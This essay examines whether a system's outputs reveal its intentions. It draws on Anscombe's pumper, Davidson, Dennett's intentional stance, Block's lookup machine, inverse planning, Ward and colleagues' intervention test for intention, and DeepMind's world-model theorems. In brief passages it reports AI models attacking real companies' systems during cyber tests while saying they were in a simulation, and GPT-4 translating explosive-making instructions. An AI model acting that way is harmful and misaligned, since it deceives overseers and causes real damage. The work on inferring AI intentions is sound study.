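# Can a system's outputs show what it is doing in the world? Action, effect, intention and the internal model

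## One movement, several possible acts

The philosophy of action studies what separates the things an agent does from the things that happen to it, and what makes a piece of behaviour one act and not another. People judge one another, and now machines, by what they can observe, such as movements, words and commands sent over a network. These observations are often enough to identify the act. Sometimes, though, two very different acts look alike from outside, and to tell them apart an observer has to find out what the situation was, what the agent took it to be, or what the agent was trying to achieve.

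A robot arm stands in front of a closed door. Its controller sends the motors a fixed sequence of commands that set the torque at each joint and how long it lasts, and the arm pushes the door. The commands are the same whether or not a person is standing behind the door, and whether or not the robot represents a person there.

| | The robot represents no one behind the door | The robot represents a person behind the door |
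|---|---|---|
| **No one is there** | An ordinary opening | A mistaken belief that the door will strike a person |
| **A person is there** | An accident | A knowing injury |

The motor commands are identical in all four cases, so an observer who has only the command log can't tell which case it came from. With a camera in the corridor, the observer could tell which row applies, but not which column.

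The example depends on the sequence being fixed. Many robots use force sensors to correct their movements, and the commands of such a robot would change, but only after the door had hit someone. Software has the same problem. A network command that solves an exercise on a practice machine would be a break-in if the machine belonged to a company. In cyber tests up to 2026, AI models attacked real companies' systems while saying they were in a simulation.

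### The terms

An *output* is anything a system emits that an observer can record, such as a motor command, a line of text or a network command. The *external state* is the state of the world outside the system, whether or not the system represents it correctly. An *effect* is a change in the external state that an output causes. All four pushes have the same output, but only those in the bottom row have the effect of injuring someone.

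An *internal representation* is a state inside the system that stands for something outside it and that the system uses in choosing outputs. A video file that the controller never reads is not a representation in this sense, however clear the picture. A representation is in use if it could have changed the output, even if it didn't. The robot in the table pushes in the same way whether or not it represents a person, but it checks that representation before starting the sequence, and with another goal or a stricter rule about people, it would have stayed still. An agent's *policy* is the complete rule by which it maps situations and goals to outputs, including situations nobody ever observes. One push is the policy's output for a single combination of situation and goal.

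A *world model* is an internal representation that predicts how the external state will change under each possible action. A robot could represent a person behind the door without predicting what a push would do to her. The right-hand column of the table applies only if the robot makes such a prediction, and "the robot expects an injury" means only that its world model predicts one. An *intention* is the outcome an agent acts to bring about, which the table does not show.

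### The man at the pump

The standard example of one movement with many descriptions comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In a passage from *Intention* (1957), reprinted in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention*, she imagines a man working the handle of a pump that fills a house's drinking-water cistern. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects nobody notices until they are past cure. The house belongs to party chiefs and their families. The chiefs control a great state, are exterminating the Jews and may be planning a world war. The poisoner thinks good men will take power once the chiefs are dead, and he has told the man at the pump all of this. As the man pumps, his muscles contract, his arm throws a shadow on a rockery that looks from one spot like a face, and the pump clicks out a rhythm. Anscombe asks what he is doing.

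Anscombe answers that he is doing one thing, and that many descriptions of it are true. A man sawing one of Smith's oak planks is performing a single act, but he may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is oak or that it is Smith's. So an act is intentional only *under a description*, and Anscombe finds the right descriptions by asking "Why?" in the sense that calls for the agent's reason. The man at the pump is moving his arm because he is pumping, pumping because he is filling the cistern, and filling the cistern because he is poisoning the household. Each answer gives a wider description of the same movement, and gives the intention with which he does what the previous answer described. If someone asks why he is tapping out that rhythm and he replies that he wasn't aware of it, the question doesn't apply, because he is not tapping it out intentionally. The chain of answers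 can also extend to future aims, beyond any description of what is now happening, as Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* points out. The pumper's chain might end with the better government he hopes for.

Very little of this depends on how the man's arm moves. If the source were clean, the same strokes would only fill a tank. If the source were poisoned and nobody had told him, he would poison the household unintentionally. If the source were clean but the poisoner had told him it was poisoned, he would pump while falsely believing that he was killing people. Together with the original case, these match the four cases of the door, with the poison in place of the person.

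Anscombe argues against treating intention as a private event behind the movement. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, quotes her claim that what a man physically does is the first thing to consider in the enquiry, not the last. She also denies that an inner act settles the matter. In Speaks's example, a man who says to himself "I hereby intend to be honest" as a joke doesn't form that intention by saying so. Speaks is not persuaded by the first point if Anscombe means it as an argument about what intentions are. Physicists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device, but it doesn't follow that electrons depend on blips. This objection seems right. What an intention consists in is a separate question from how anyone finds out about it, so behaviour could be the best evidence for intentions without being what they are made of.

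### The man at the switch

The American philosopher Donald Davidson makes a similar point with a light switch. In a 1963 essay reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. He adds that a reason for an act, under a given description, pairs a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind with a belief that this act, so described, is of that kind. The man wanted the light on and believed that flipping the switch would turn it on, but he had no such attitude and belief about alerting prowlers. Both effects occurred and came from the same finger movement, so the difference between them lies in his beliefs and wants rather than in the output or the effect.

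A person with a false belief can do something he did not intend. In a later essay, Davidson considers an officer who aims a torpedo at a ship he takes for the *Tirpitz* and sinks the *Bismarck*. Sinking the *Bismarck* is something the officer did, because it is the same event as his intentional attempt to sink the other ship. Davidson holds that a person is the agent of an event if what he did was intentional under some description. A man who deliberately empties a cup of coffee, thinking it is tea, is therefore the agent of the spilling, but he is not if the coffee spills because somebody jiggles his hand.

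In the door example, this means that even the accident is the robot's doing, provided that it pushed in order to open the door. If a technician had shoved the unpowered arm against the door, the accident would not be the robot's doing, and the log of commands would be empty. Outputs therefore help to show whether the robot acted, even when they don't settle what it did. Davidson sums up his view as "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature" (quoted in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*).

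Davidson also holds that the reason must cause the act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus has some. Both wants give him a reason to go, but he goes only because of the haircut, and Davidson thinks that only a causal link can mark the difference. Critics who reject the causal account reply that "what if" facts can mark it, such as whether Larry would have gone if Gus had stopped cutting hair. The dispute is still open, but on either view a full list of Larry's beliefs and wants would include both the soda and the haircut, and would not by itself show which one he acted on.

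Davidson saw that a causal link is not sufficient either. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he never chose to let go.

### What an agent foresees and what it acts for

Anscombe considers a variation on the pump example that matters for machines. Suppose the man knows that the water will poison the household but says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. This reply is not the kind of answer to "Why?" that makes the poisoning intentional. If it is true, the deaths are a *foreseen side effect*, an outcome that the agent expects but does not aim at. Anscombe then asks whether a man can determine his intentions just by saying what they are. This worry is serious because anyone could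 give the same reply, including a man who wants the party chiefs dead but would rather not admit it, and his pumping would look the same.

The distinction between intended and foreseen effects is important in ethics. In "Mr Truman's Degree", a pamphlet against Oxford's plan to honour the American president who ordered the atomic bombings, Anscombe argued that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to an end is always murder. She held that attacking munitions factories and dockyards as carefully as possible is not necessarily murder, even though the attacker is certain to kill some innocent people. An outcome that an agent chooses as a means therefore counts as intended, however much the agent regrets it. Nor does she think that calling deaths a side effect excuses them. She writes that unscrupulousness about the possibilities turns such an attack into murder. Some legal writers use "intended"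 more broadly and call foreseen side effects "obliquely" intended. The narrower sense is more useful here because it distinguishes what an agent expects from what it aims at.

The narrower sense of intention divides the table's "knowing injury" into two cases. One robot pushes to knock the person down. Another pushes to get through the doorway, and its world model predicts the injury. The two robots can have the same output, external state, effect and predicted injury but different intentions.

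So there are three things to ask about any act: what happened, what the agent expected to happen, and what it acted for.

| Case | What happened | What the agent expected | What the agent acted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switch | The room lit up and a prowler took warning | The room would light up | Light |
| The torpedo | The *Bismarck* sank | The *Tirpitz* would sink | Sinking the *Tirpitz* |
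| The pumper who wants the chiefs dead | The cistern filled with poisoned water | The household would die | Their deaths, and a better government |
| The pumper who is only doing his job | The cistern filled with poisoned water | The household would die | Doing his job |
| The robot that wants the doorway | The door struck a person | The door would strike a person | Getting through |

The evidence for each column is in a different place. Davidson observes that naming an act's outcome describes the act as a cause, while naming its purpose describes it as an effect of the desire that produced it. An investigator can learn what happened by inspecting the corridor, the cistern or the seabed. What the agent expected and wanted came before the movement, and the two pumpers show that we can know everything an agent expected and still not know its purpose.

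### Two jobs for an internal model

A robot's "internal model" can serve two purposes, which people tend to conflate. The robot may use it to distinguish a door with a clear corridor behind it from a door with a person behind it, so that it can hold still when someone is there. An engineer may also be able to inspect the model afterwards to find out whether the robot had registered the person.

A system can use information about a person to control its movements without making that information readable to an observer, and it can display the information without using it. A neural network might track people well and stop for them even though nobody can decode the numbers that do the tracking. A status screen might show "person detected" while the controller ignores the detector, in which case the message the observer reads played no part in the push. If the robot cannot register the person,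 the likely result is an accident. If the observer cannot read what the robot registered, the corridor is no more dangerous than before, but nobody can tell whether the injury was an accident.

Reading a model may also fail to reveal a reason. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, a 2025 workshop paper, Zhang and Varshney apply Anscombe's account to a man who has an AI tool draw part of his sketch. Asked why the shading came out that way, he can only answer that the tool did it. They separate two obstacles. The workings may be too complex to follow, or people may follow them and find nothing they would recognise as a reason. They also claim that AI systems cannot take part in giving reasons at all, because the systems lack consciousness. They argue for this philosophically and do not test it. The door example doesn't depend on that claim, because it requires only a machine that selects its outputs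 for the outcomes they lead to.

There are three positions on how much an observer has to know. The first is that an agent's outputs, across a wide enough range of situations, show what it is doing and for what purpose. The second is that behaviour does not settle the intention, because agents with different beliefs and aims can produce the same outputs. An observer therefore also needs to know the external state and how the agent represents it. The third is that only the effect should be judged, because what matters is the injury behind the door, which is the same whatever the robot represented or aimed at.

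## The case that behaviour is enough

The four cases of the door show that a single push tells us very little about what the robot intends. People who think behaviour is enough can accept this, because their claim is about the robot's whole policy: what it does when the corridor is empty, when it is crowded, when there is another way through, and when someone walks up while it is waiting. On this view, an observer who knew the whole policy would know everything about what the robot intends.

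The claim has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form is that varied behaviour is enough evidence to identify an intention, whatever intentions consist in. The stronger form is that intentions are patterns in behaviour, so an observer who knows the pattern has nothing left to find out. Speaks's example of electrons and blips shows why the weaker form doesn't imply the stronger one, which therefore needs its own argument. The best-known argument for it comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett.

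### Dennett's intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett examined systems whose behaviour people can sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. He later called this strategy the *intentional stance*. To use it, an observer asks what the system ought to believe, given what it has been exposed to, and what it ought to want, given its interests. She then predicts that it will do whatever makes sense in light of those beliefs and desires.

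Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting things. From the *physical stance*, an engineer would predict the door robot's next movement from its masses, currents and friction. From the *design stance*, she would ignore those details, assume that the robot works as its manual describes, and predict that it will push when someone presses the start button. From the intentional stance, she would reason that the robot wants to get through, has registered a person and has a rule against hurting people, so it will wait.

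Dennett's account of belief makes this more than a handy way of talking. His 1981 essay *True Believers* describes two opposed views. For a realist, asking whether someone has a particular belief is like asking whether she has a particular virus, because there is an objective fact inside her that outsiders can often guess reliably. For an interpretationist, it is more like asking whether she has style or talent, where the answer depends on the questioner's interests. Dennett takes something from each view. He thinks beliefs are perfectly objective, but that an observer can pick them out only by using the intentional stance, and can confirm them only by seeing whether the predictions succeed. On his account, no further inner fact could decide whether the robot *really* wants to get through or only behaves as though it did. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a line between systems that really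 have beliefs and those, such as thermostats, that people merely find it convenient to treat that way.

Dennett answers the objection that this makes beliefs a matter of taste by imagining Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They don't need beliefs and desires to predict what people do, and people are as simple to them as thermostats are to us. But a human who predicts her neighbours' actions from what they believe and want will still keep being right. The Martians will have no explanation for her success, because the particles could have reached the same result by many different routes. Dennett concludes that what people do follows real patterns, which hold up "not quite inexorably but with great vigor" (quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*).

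A robot could show the same kind of pattern. Suppose it finds the door locked and goes to fetch a key, finds the key missing and goes round to another entrance, and stops once it is inside. A list of its motor commands would look like unrelated movements, but the hypothesis that it wants to get inside predicts them all.

Dennett accepts that when a system is irrational or its circumstances are strange, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires it has. His ally Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), reports that Dennett saw this as the main difference between them, with Bennett holding that such attributions can always be highly determinate. So two people can agree that only behaviour counts and still disagree about whether it always determines what a system believes and wants.

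Dennett's patterns are found in everything a system does, but in practice an observer sees only a sample of it. The attribution "it wants to get inside" may predict a robot's behaviour perfectly in a hundred empty corridors and fail in the first crowded one. The stance by itself doesn't provide a way to measure how strongly the sample supports one attribution over another.

### Working backwards from behaviour to aim

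Inverse planning is a way of measuring that support. A planner starts with a goal and a model of the environment and works out what to do. An observer can run this in the other direction, starting with the behaviour and the environment and working out the goal. The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed this in 2009 as an account of how people understand one another's actions. For each goal the agent might have, the observer asks how likely an agent with that goal would be to behave in this way. She then combines the answer with how likely she thought the goal was beforehand, using Bayes' rule:

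P(harm | behaviour) = P(behaviour | harm) × P(harm) / P(behaviour)

Suppose the robot aims either to harm someone or simply to open the door, and the observer starts with a 1% probability that it aims to harm. She then sees it push the door. The robot would be equally likely to push with either aim, so her probability stays at 1%. It would still be 1% after a thousand more pushes of the same kind.

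Now suppose that the robot also waits until someone steps into the doorway before it pushes. A robot that aims to harm would do this 80% of the time, and one that only wants the door open would do it 5% of the time, perhaps because of a slow computation. The new probability of harm is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.008 / 0.0575 ≈ 14%

That is still weak evidence against the robot. But if it does the same thing a second time, the probability rises to about 72%, and after a third time to about 98%, provided that its aim is the only thing linking the three occasions. The amount of behaviour observed matters less than whether some of it comes from situations where robots with different aims would act differently.

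The hard part is estimating the 80% and the 5%, which the observer has to work out from a view of what the robot can detect and how it plans. Suppose a safety sensor makes the robot pause at any movement, but then wrongly indicates that the way is clear. A robot that only wanted the door open might then wait until someone stepped into the doorway just as often as a malicious one, and the probability of harm would stay at 1%. The observer therefore has to make assumptions about what the robot represents in order to infer what it wants.

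Inverse reinforcement learning, a closely related method in machine learning, uses an agent's behaviour to infer its *reward function*, a numerical score for how much the agent values each outcome. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that an observer can fully determine this function only if she knows the agent's best policy in several different environments. This fits the view that behaviour is enough, because that view has always been about behaviour across many situations.

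### Changing the situation to test an intention

An observer who can experiment can prompt revealing behaviour instead of waiting for it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build a definition of intention on this idea. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it if that action were also guaranteed to produce the outcome. In their first example, a woman waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were going to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth.

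The definition separates aims from foreseen side effects. In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if something else were certain to destroy the car, but not if the money were coming anyway. So he intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car. The definition also counts means as intended, as Anscombe does. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it could skip that step if the beans were certain to arrive without its help.

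Ward and colleagues give two formal versions of this definition. The first, *subjective intention*, uses the agent's own model of what causes what and a measure of how much the agent values each result, its utility. Let π be the policy the agent follows and π′ another policy it could have followed. The agent subjectively intends a set of outcomes Y if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′, with Y held as it would be under π

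and if no smaller set of outcomes meets the condition. The requirement for the smallest set keeps out side effects, which could otherwise be added to the agent's real reasons without making any difference. The definition also applies circumstance by circumstance. A spy who signals a submarine into a minefield doesn't intend that result on an occasion when the signal never arrives and the submarine goes there by chance.

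An outsider usually can't inspect the agent's model or its utilities. The second version, *behavioural intention*, therefore replaces the comparison of utilities with something she can observe without knowing the agent's goals in advance. She fixes the outcomes in Y in the actual environment and sees whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and if fixing fewer outcomes would not have changed the policy, the agent behaviourally intends the outcomes in Y.

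In the door example, the simplest intervention is to remove the person and see whether the robot still pushes. Strictly, the definition requires making the injury certain rather than impossible, but nobody would run that experiment, and in both cases the push no longer affects whether anyone gets hurt. A second intervention is to open another doorway so the robot can get through without pushing.

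| What the robot pushes for | Person removed | Second doorway open | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting through | Pushes | Doesn't push | Doesn't push |
| Knocking the person down | Doesn't push | Pushes | Doesn't push |
| Both, either being reason enough | Pushes | Pushes | Doesn't push |

An observer who only removed the person would wrongly conclude that the robot in the bottom row didn't intend the injury. That robot stops only when both changes are made, so the smallest set contains both outcomes and the robot counts as intending both. The second doorway is enough to stop the robot that only wants to get through, so its smallest set leaves out the injury, which doesn't count as intended. The test therefore separates the two robots behind the "knowing injury", the one that pushes to hurt someone and the one that only expects to hurt someone.

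The two kinds of intention don't always agree. Ward and colleagues prove that they coincide under two conditions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that its policy has the highest available expected utility under every intervention, and it must depart from a default policy only when doing so gives strictly higher expected utility. Real agents can fail either condition. A robot that wants to hurt someone may not notice that she has left and may push at the empty doorway, so the test will find no intention to hurt her. Another robot may notice but keep pushing out of habit, or because pushing doesn't lower its expected utility.

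False beliefs cause a further problem, because the observer fixes outcomes in the actual world while the agent acts on its own model of that world. Ward and colleagues use an old philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The pedestrian's death and the uncle's death are the same event in the actual world, but they are separate in Louis's model, and he wanted only his uncle's death.

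The behavioural definition also covers many systems. A thermostat turns the heating off when somebody lights a fire, so it passes the test for intending a warm room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may ascribe intentions to anything that adapts, and say that it fits better the more a system behaves like a rational agent. Dennett would probably accept this, but anyone who thinks a thermostat has no intentions will want more than this test.

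### The test on a game-playing agent and a language model

Ward and colleagues apply the test to two kinds of AI system. One is an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When di Langosco and colleagues put the coin directly in front of the agent instead, it kept running to the right. Its policy didn't change even though the coin was almost guaranteed, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for that policy. Another agent, trained on levels with the coin in many different places, stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it, so by the behavioural definition it intended to get the coin. Both agents ran right and collected the coin in the original levels, so only the intervention showed the difference between them. Ward and colleagues concede that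 checking every possible smallest set of outcomes is infeasible in practice.

The other system is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Ward and colleagues told it to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned bananas unprompted, and continued when the user mentioned apples instead. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call emergency services and not to self-treat. When told that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. These are individual demonstrations, and they rest on the assumption that a change in the meaning of the reply is a change of policy.

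A user gave GPT-4 instructions in French for making C-4, an explosive, and asked for an English translation, which GPT-4 supplied. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the definition wrongly implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4, because it stopped helping once that outcome was guaranteed.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, and so was in the same position as Louis. Or it may have understood the text from the start, and naming the explosive made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In that case, they say, teaching the user may have been intentional. In both explanations, the word "C-4" caused the refusal, not the guarantee. A control prompt that named C-4 without claiming any knowledge of how to make it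 would show whether that is right, but not whether the true explanation is the one about what the model represented or the one about what it was trying to do.

### Recovering a world model from choices

Ward and colleagues' test assumes that the observer and the agent share a model of the environment. Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, address this assumption by proving that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out from its policy alone how the environment responds to each action.

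The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The proof also assumes that the agent can always observe the current state, chooses its actions without randomness, and can be given goals by an observer, such as getting to the kitchen eventually and turning on the dishwasher in the next step. A goal can be a sequence of several such steps, and it can also allow alternatives. The number of steps in its longest sequence is its *depth*, n.

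The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal with a certain probability, the agent has to achieve it with at least (1 − δ) times that probability, where δ is its maximum failure rate. Let p be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Theorem 1 states that the agent's policy fixes an estimate of p, written p̂, for every such transition, and that the error is at most

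|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a door that opens on 70% of pushes, the bound on the error is about 0.14 if an agent performs perfectly on goals of depth 21, and about 0.05 if it does so at depth 201. An agent that manages only a tenth of the best success rate at depth 201 has the same bound as the perfect agent at depth 21. So even an agent that performs poorly must have learned a good deal about its environment if it can achieve long sequences of goals at all.

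Richens and colleagues prove this with a series of either-or questions. For the door, the observer might give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can raise its left arm, then push the door ten separate times and have it open at most k times, or raise its right arm, then push ten times and have it open more than k times. Whether the door opens on each push is a matter of chance, so the best the robot can do is choose the likelier alternative, and its first arm movement shows which one it chose.

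The observer repeats the question with larger and larger values of k. If the door opens on 70% of pushes, the probability of six or fewer openings in ten is about 35%, and the probability of seven or fewer is about 62%. A perfect robot will therefore switch arms when k reaches 7. Richens and colleagues' algorithm subtracts a half from that value and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With a hundred pushes per question, the estimate would be 0.695. An imperfect robot might switch a little early or late, which is why δ appears in the bound.

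The observer needs only the robot's first movement, so the robot never has to make any of the pushes. The algorithm doesn't use the robot's internal workings, so it would also work on a system whose owner keeps those secret. But the observer must be able to set goals, so someone with only a log of past pushes could not use it.

Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with an older way of inferring beliefs from choices. Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that if an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, it behaves as if it were maximising some utility given some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues object that it may be possible to fit beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that picks actions at random, so such a fit doesn't show what the agent has learned. Their own theorem assumes that the agent succeeds at goals in the real environment. This also helps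 Dennett's case, because it gives a reason to take some attributions more seriously than others.

The bound is least informative for rare outcomes, such as the injury that matters most in the door example. If a push injures someone one time in a hundred, the bound on the error for a perfect agent at depth 201 is about 0.01. That is as large as the probability itself, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned about the risk. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited skill or short horizons need not learn rare transitions. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is a serious restriction here because a death can't be reversed, even if the door can be closed again.

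### What the experiment and the second theorem add

The experiment used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. Richens and colleagues trained ten agents on each amount of random exploration, from 500 to 10,000 steps, then queried them using a simpler version of the algorithm. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 200. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the condition of Theorem 1, but the method still worked well on average.

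This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each agent built an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The algorithm had access only to the policy, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover an agent's model from its choices when it has one. It doesn't test whether an agent designed without a model will develop one anyway, a claim that rests on the proof.

The least experienced agents, with 500 steps of experience, had an average error of 0.157 at depth 50 and 0.155 at depth 600. Deeper questions could not make up for what these agents had never learned, which suggests that the questions were recovering the agents' own mistaken picture of the world. Richens and colleagues show that the theorem can be restated to cover any agent that performs well by the standards of its own model, accurate or not. The same algorithm then recovers that model. This version is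 closer to what the door example requires, since it would reveal what the robot expects, but it assumes that the robot has a model and acts consistently with it.

Theorem 2 shows that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes places no limit on what the transition probabilities could be, even if the agent is perfect. The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is then equally good whether the door opens 1% or 99% of the time, so the agent's choices don't reveal the probability. More generally, an agent trying to get the door open on the next step needs to know only which action is most likely to open it, not how likely that action is to work. A robot that reacts from moment to moment can therefore do its job without a world model, and we can't recover one by questioning it.

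Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it for anything in particular, such as planning, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. A robot's policy might encode the fact that a push will hurt whoever is behind the door, even if that fact had no influence on a particular push. So the theorem can't show that the robot injured someone knowingly rather than by accident.

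Inverse planning works out the goal from the policy and the environment, while Richens and colleagues work out the environment from the policy and the goal. An observer who knows neither what the robot wants nor what it expects can't simply run one method after the other, because each needs the other's result first. Different pairs of beliefs and aims could therefore fit the same behaviour, and critics of the view concentrate on this point.

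### Agents that act by chance or can't see everything

Theorem 1 assumes that an agent never acts randomly and sees everything around it, which is unrealistic for most robots. In February 2026, Cifuentes removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. If a robot acts with some randomness, the observer looks at which arm it is more likely to raise. The error still shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer. However, the failure rate now has to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin at every either-or question would always do at least half as well as the best agent, and its answers would reveal nothing.

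Cifuentes also shows that the questions can be much simpler. Richens and colleagues use goals that combine a huge number of possible sequences, but offering two is enough, such as the door opening on r pushes in a row or staying shut on s pushes in a row. For an agent that acts without randomness, the error then shrinks faster than in the original bound.

Surprisingly, the result for agents that can't see everything holds even in an environment where every state looks the same to the agent, so it can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that an agent in this setting can achieve the goals in the proof as well as possible by moving at random after its first action, since there is no penalty for taking a long time. Only the first choice takes skill, because the agent has to pick the likelier alternative, and to do that reliably it needs the right probabilities.

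The result also depends on how the goals are worded. They refer to the true state of the environment, not to what the agent observes, so, as Cifuentes notes, an agent can achieve a goal without realising it. For example, a robot that can't see behind the door could achieve the goal "leave nobody in the corridor hurt" for years without ever detecting a person. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the true probabilities, and he leaves open how much an observer could then recover. A robot whose only goal was that its camera never show an injury could achieve it perfectly by pushing doors it can't see behind.

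## The case that behaviour leaves the intention open

An observer could watch the robot at the door for years, learn to predict every push, and still be wrong about its aim in pushing. The philosophical argument for this view is that an intention is a cause inside the agent, and different causes can produce the same movement. The mathematical argument is that any behaviour fits many combinations of aims, beliefs and ways of choosing actions.

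### Intention as an inner cause

The philosophical argument starts from Davidson's view, known as *causalism*, that a reason must cause the act it explains. When he defended it in 1963, many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives him most of the credit for making causalism the dominant view again. The dissertation *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* (2004) argues that his standard argument for it fails.

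If causalism is right, the same movements can be different acts because they have different causes. In an excerpt used in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, the philosopher Ned Block notes that the motions of throwing could be a dance to get ants off if they had a different mental cause. Davidson discusses a driver who has good reason to signal a turn and raises his arm. Like Larry with his cream soda, the driver may have had that reason without acting on it, since he might have been waving to a friend.

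In 1963 Davidson thought that saying James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother only described his going to church more fully. The causes of the action were a belief and an attitude, and the intention was not itself a state inside him. Davidson later gave this up and treated intending as the basic notion. A robot that waits at a door, ready to push as soon as someone arrives, suggests why. It already intends to push, but there is no push yet to describe.

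Causalism allows intentions to be physical. Davidson held that every mental event is also a physical event, and that events can't differ mentally without differing physically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains. So if two robots make the same push with different intentions, there must be a physical difference somewhere, most likely in their circuits. But he also denied that strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones, so an engineer shouldn't expect to find exact rules for translating circuits into intentions.

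Dennett could accept all this, including that reasons are causes, and add that different causes will sooner or later produce different behaviour. A driver who likes waving to friends, for example, will also raise his arm where there is no turn. To answer him, a critic needs two systems that would behave alike in every possible situation and still differ in what they are doing.

### Block's machine

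Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* defends *psychologism*, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Block claims that two systems could match in everything they do, and in everything they would have done given different inputs, yet differ in that processing.

Block's machine holds a typed conversation of limited length, such as an hour. People can type only finitely many different conversations in that time, and Block supposes that programmers have listed all the ones in which the machine's replies make sense. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. Its answers are as good as a clever person's, but it only looks them up. Block concludes that it has no intelligence, and therefore that intelligence can't consist in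 behaviour alone.

A robot could work in the same way, with a table that lists, for every possible sequence of sensor readings, the motor commands a careful robot would send. It would wait for people to move, and it would fetch the key when the door was locked. But nothing in the robot would predict what a push does or select a push for its result. On the causal theory, the robot would have no aim in pushing, and any aims would belong to the people who filled in the table.

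Critics have replied that the machine falls short in its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. For example, it has nothing to say once the hour is up, whereas a person could carry on. Someone who follows Dennett could also say that the machine is intelligent, and Block's case depends on sharing his judgement that it isn't.

The table would also be too large to build. If a robot's sensors can give ten different readings at each step, a table covering a hundred steps needs 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any machine we could build that behaves as flexibly as the table must therefore compute its outputs instead of looking them all up. So Block's machine counts against the stronger claim that intentions are patterns in behaviour, but only slightly against the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence of them. The mathematical results are a bigger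 problem for the weaker claim because they apply to ordinary agents.

### One policy, many rewards

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000, in one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning, that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero for everything. No policy earns more than any other under that reward, so every policy is optimal and the zero reward fits whatever the observer sees. To exclude it, the observer has to assume that the agent wouldn't act as it does unless it gained something by doing so.

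Some of this ambiguity is harmless. A robot that values an open door at 10 and a shut one at 5 has the same preference as a robot that values them at 1 and 0. It matters more whether the robot values the open door or the sound the hinges make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, credit Amin and Singh with the remedy, which is again to watch the agent behave optimally in enough different environments. If the hinges were oiled, for instance, a robot that values the sound would behave differently from one that values the open door.

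That remedy requires an agent that always chooses optimally, and people don't. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore split a policy into two parts, a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the observed policy π if

p(R) = π

They assume, in the observer's favour, that she already knows the whole policy and how the environment works. Their first theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.

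Suppose a push opens the door 70% of the time and the door stays shut if a robot waits. Three robots could each push for a different reason.

| Robot | Value of open door | Value of shut door | Expected value of pushing | Expected value of waiting | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, wants the door open | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | −1 | Highest value |
| Perverse, wants the door shut | −1 | 1 | −0.4 | 1 | Lowest value |
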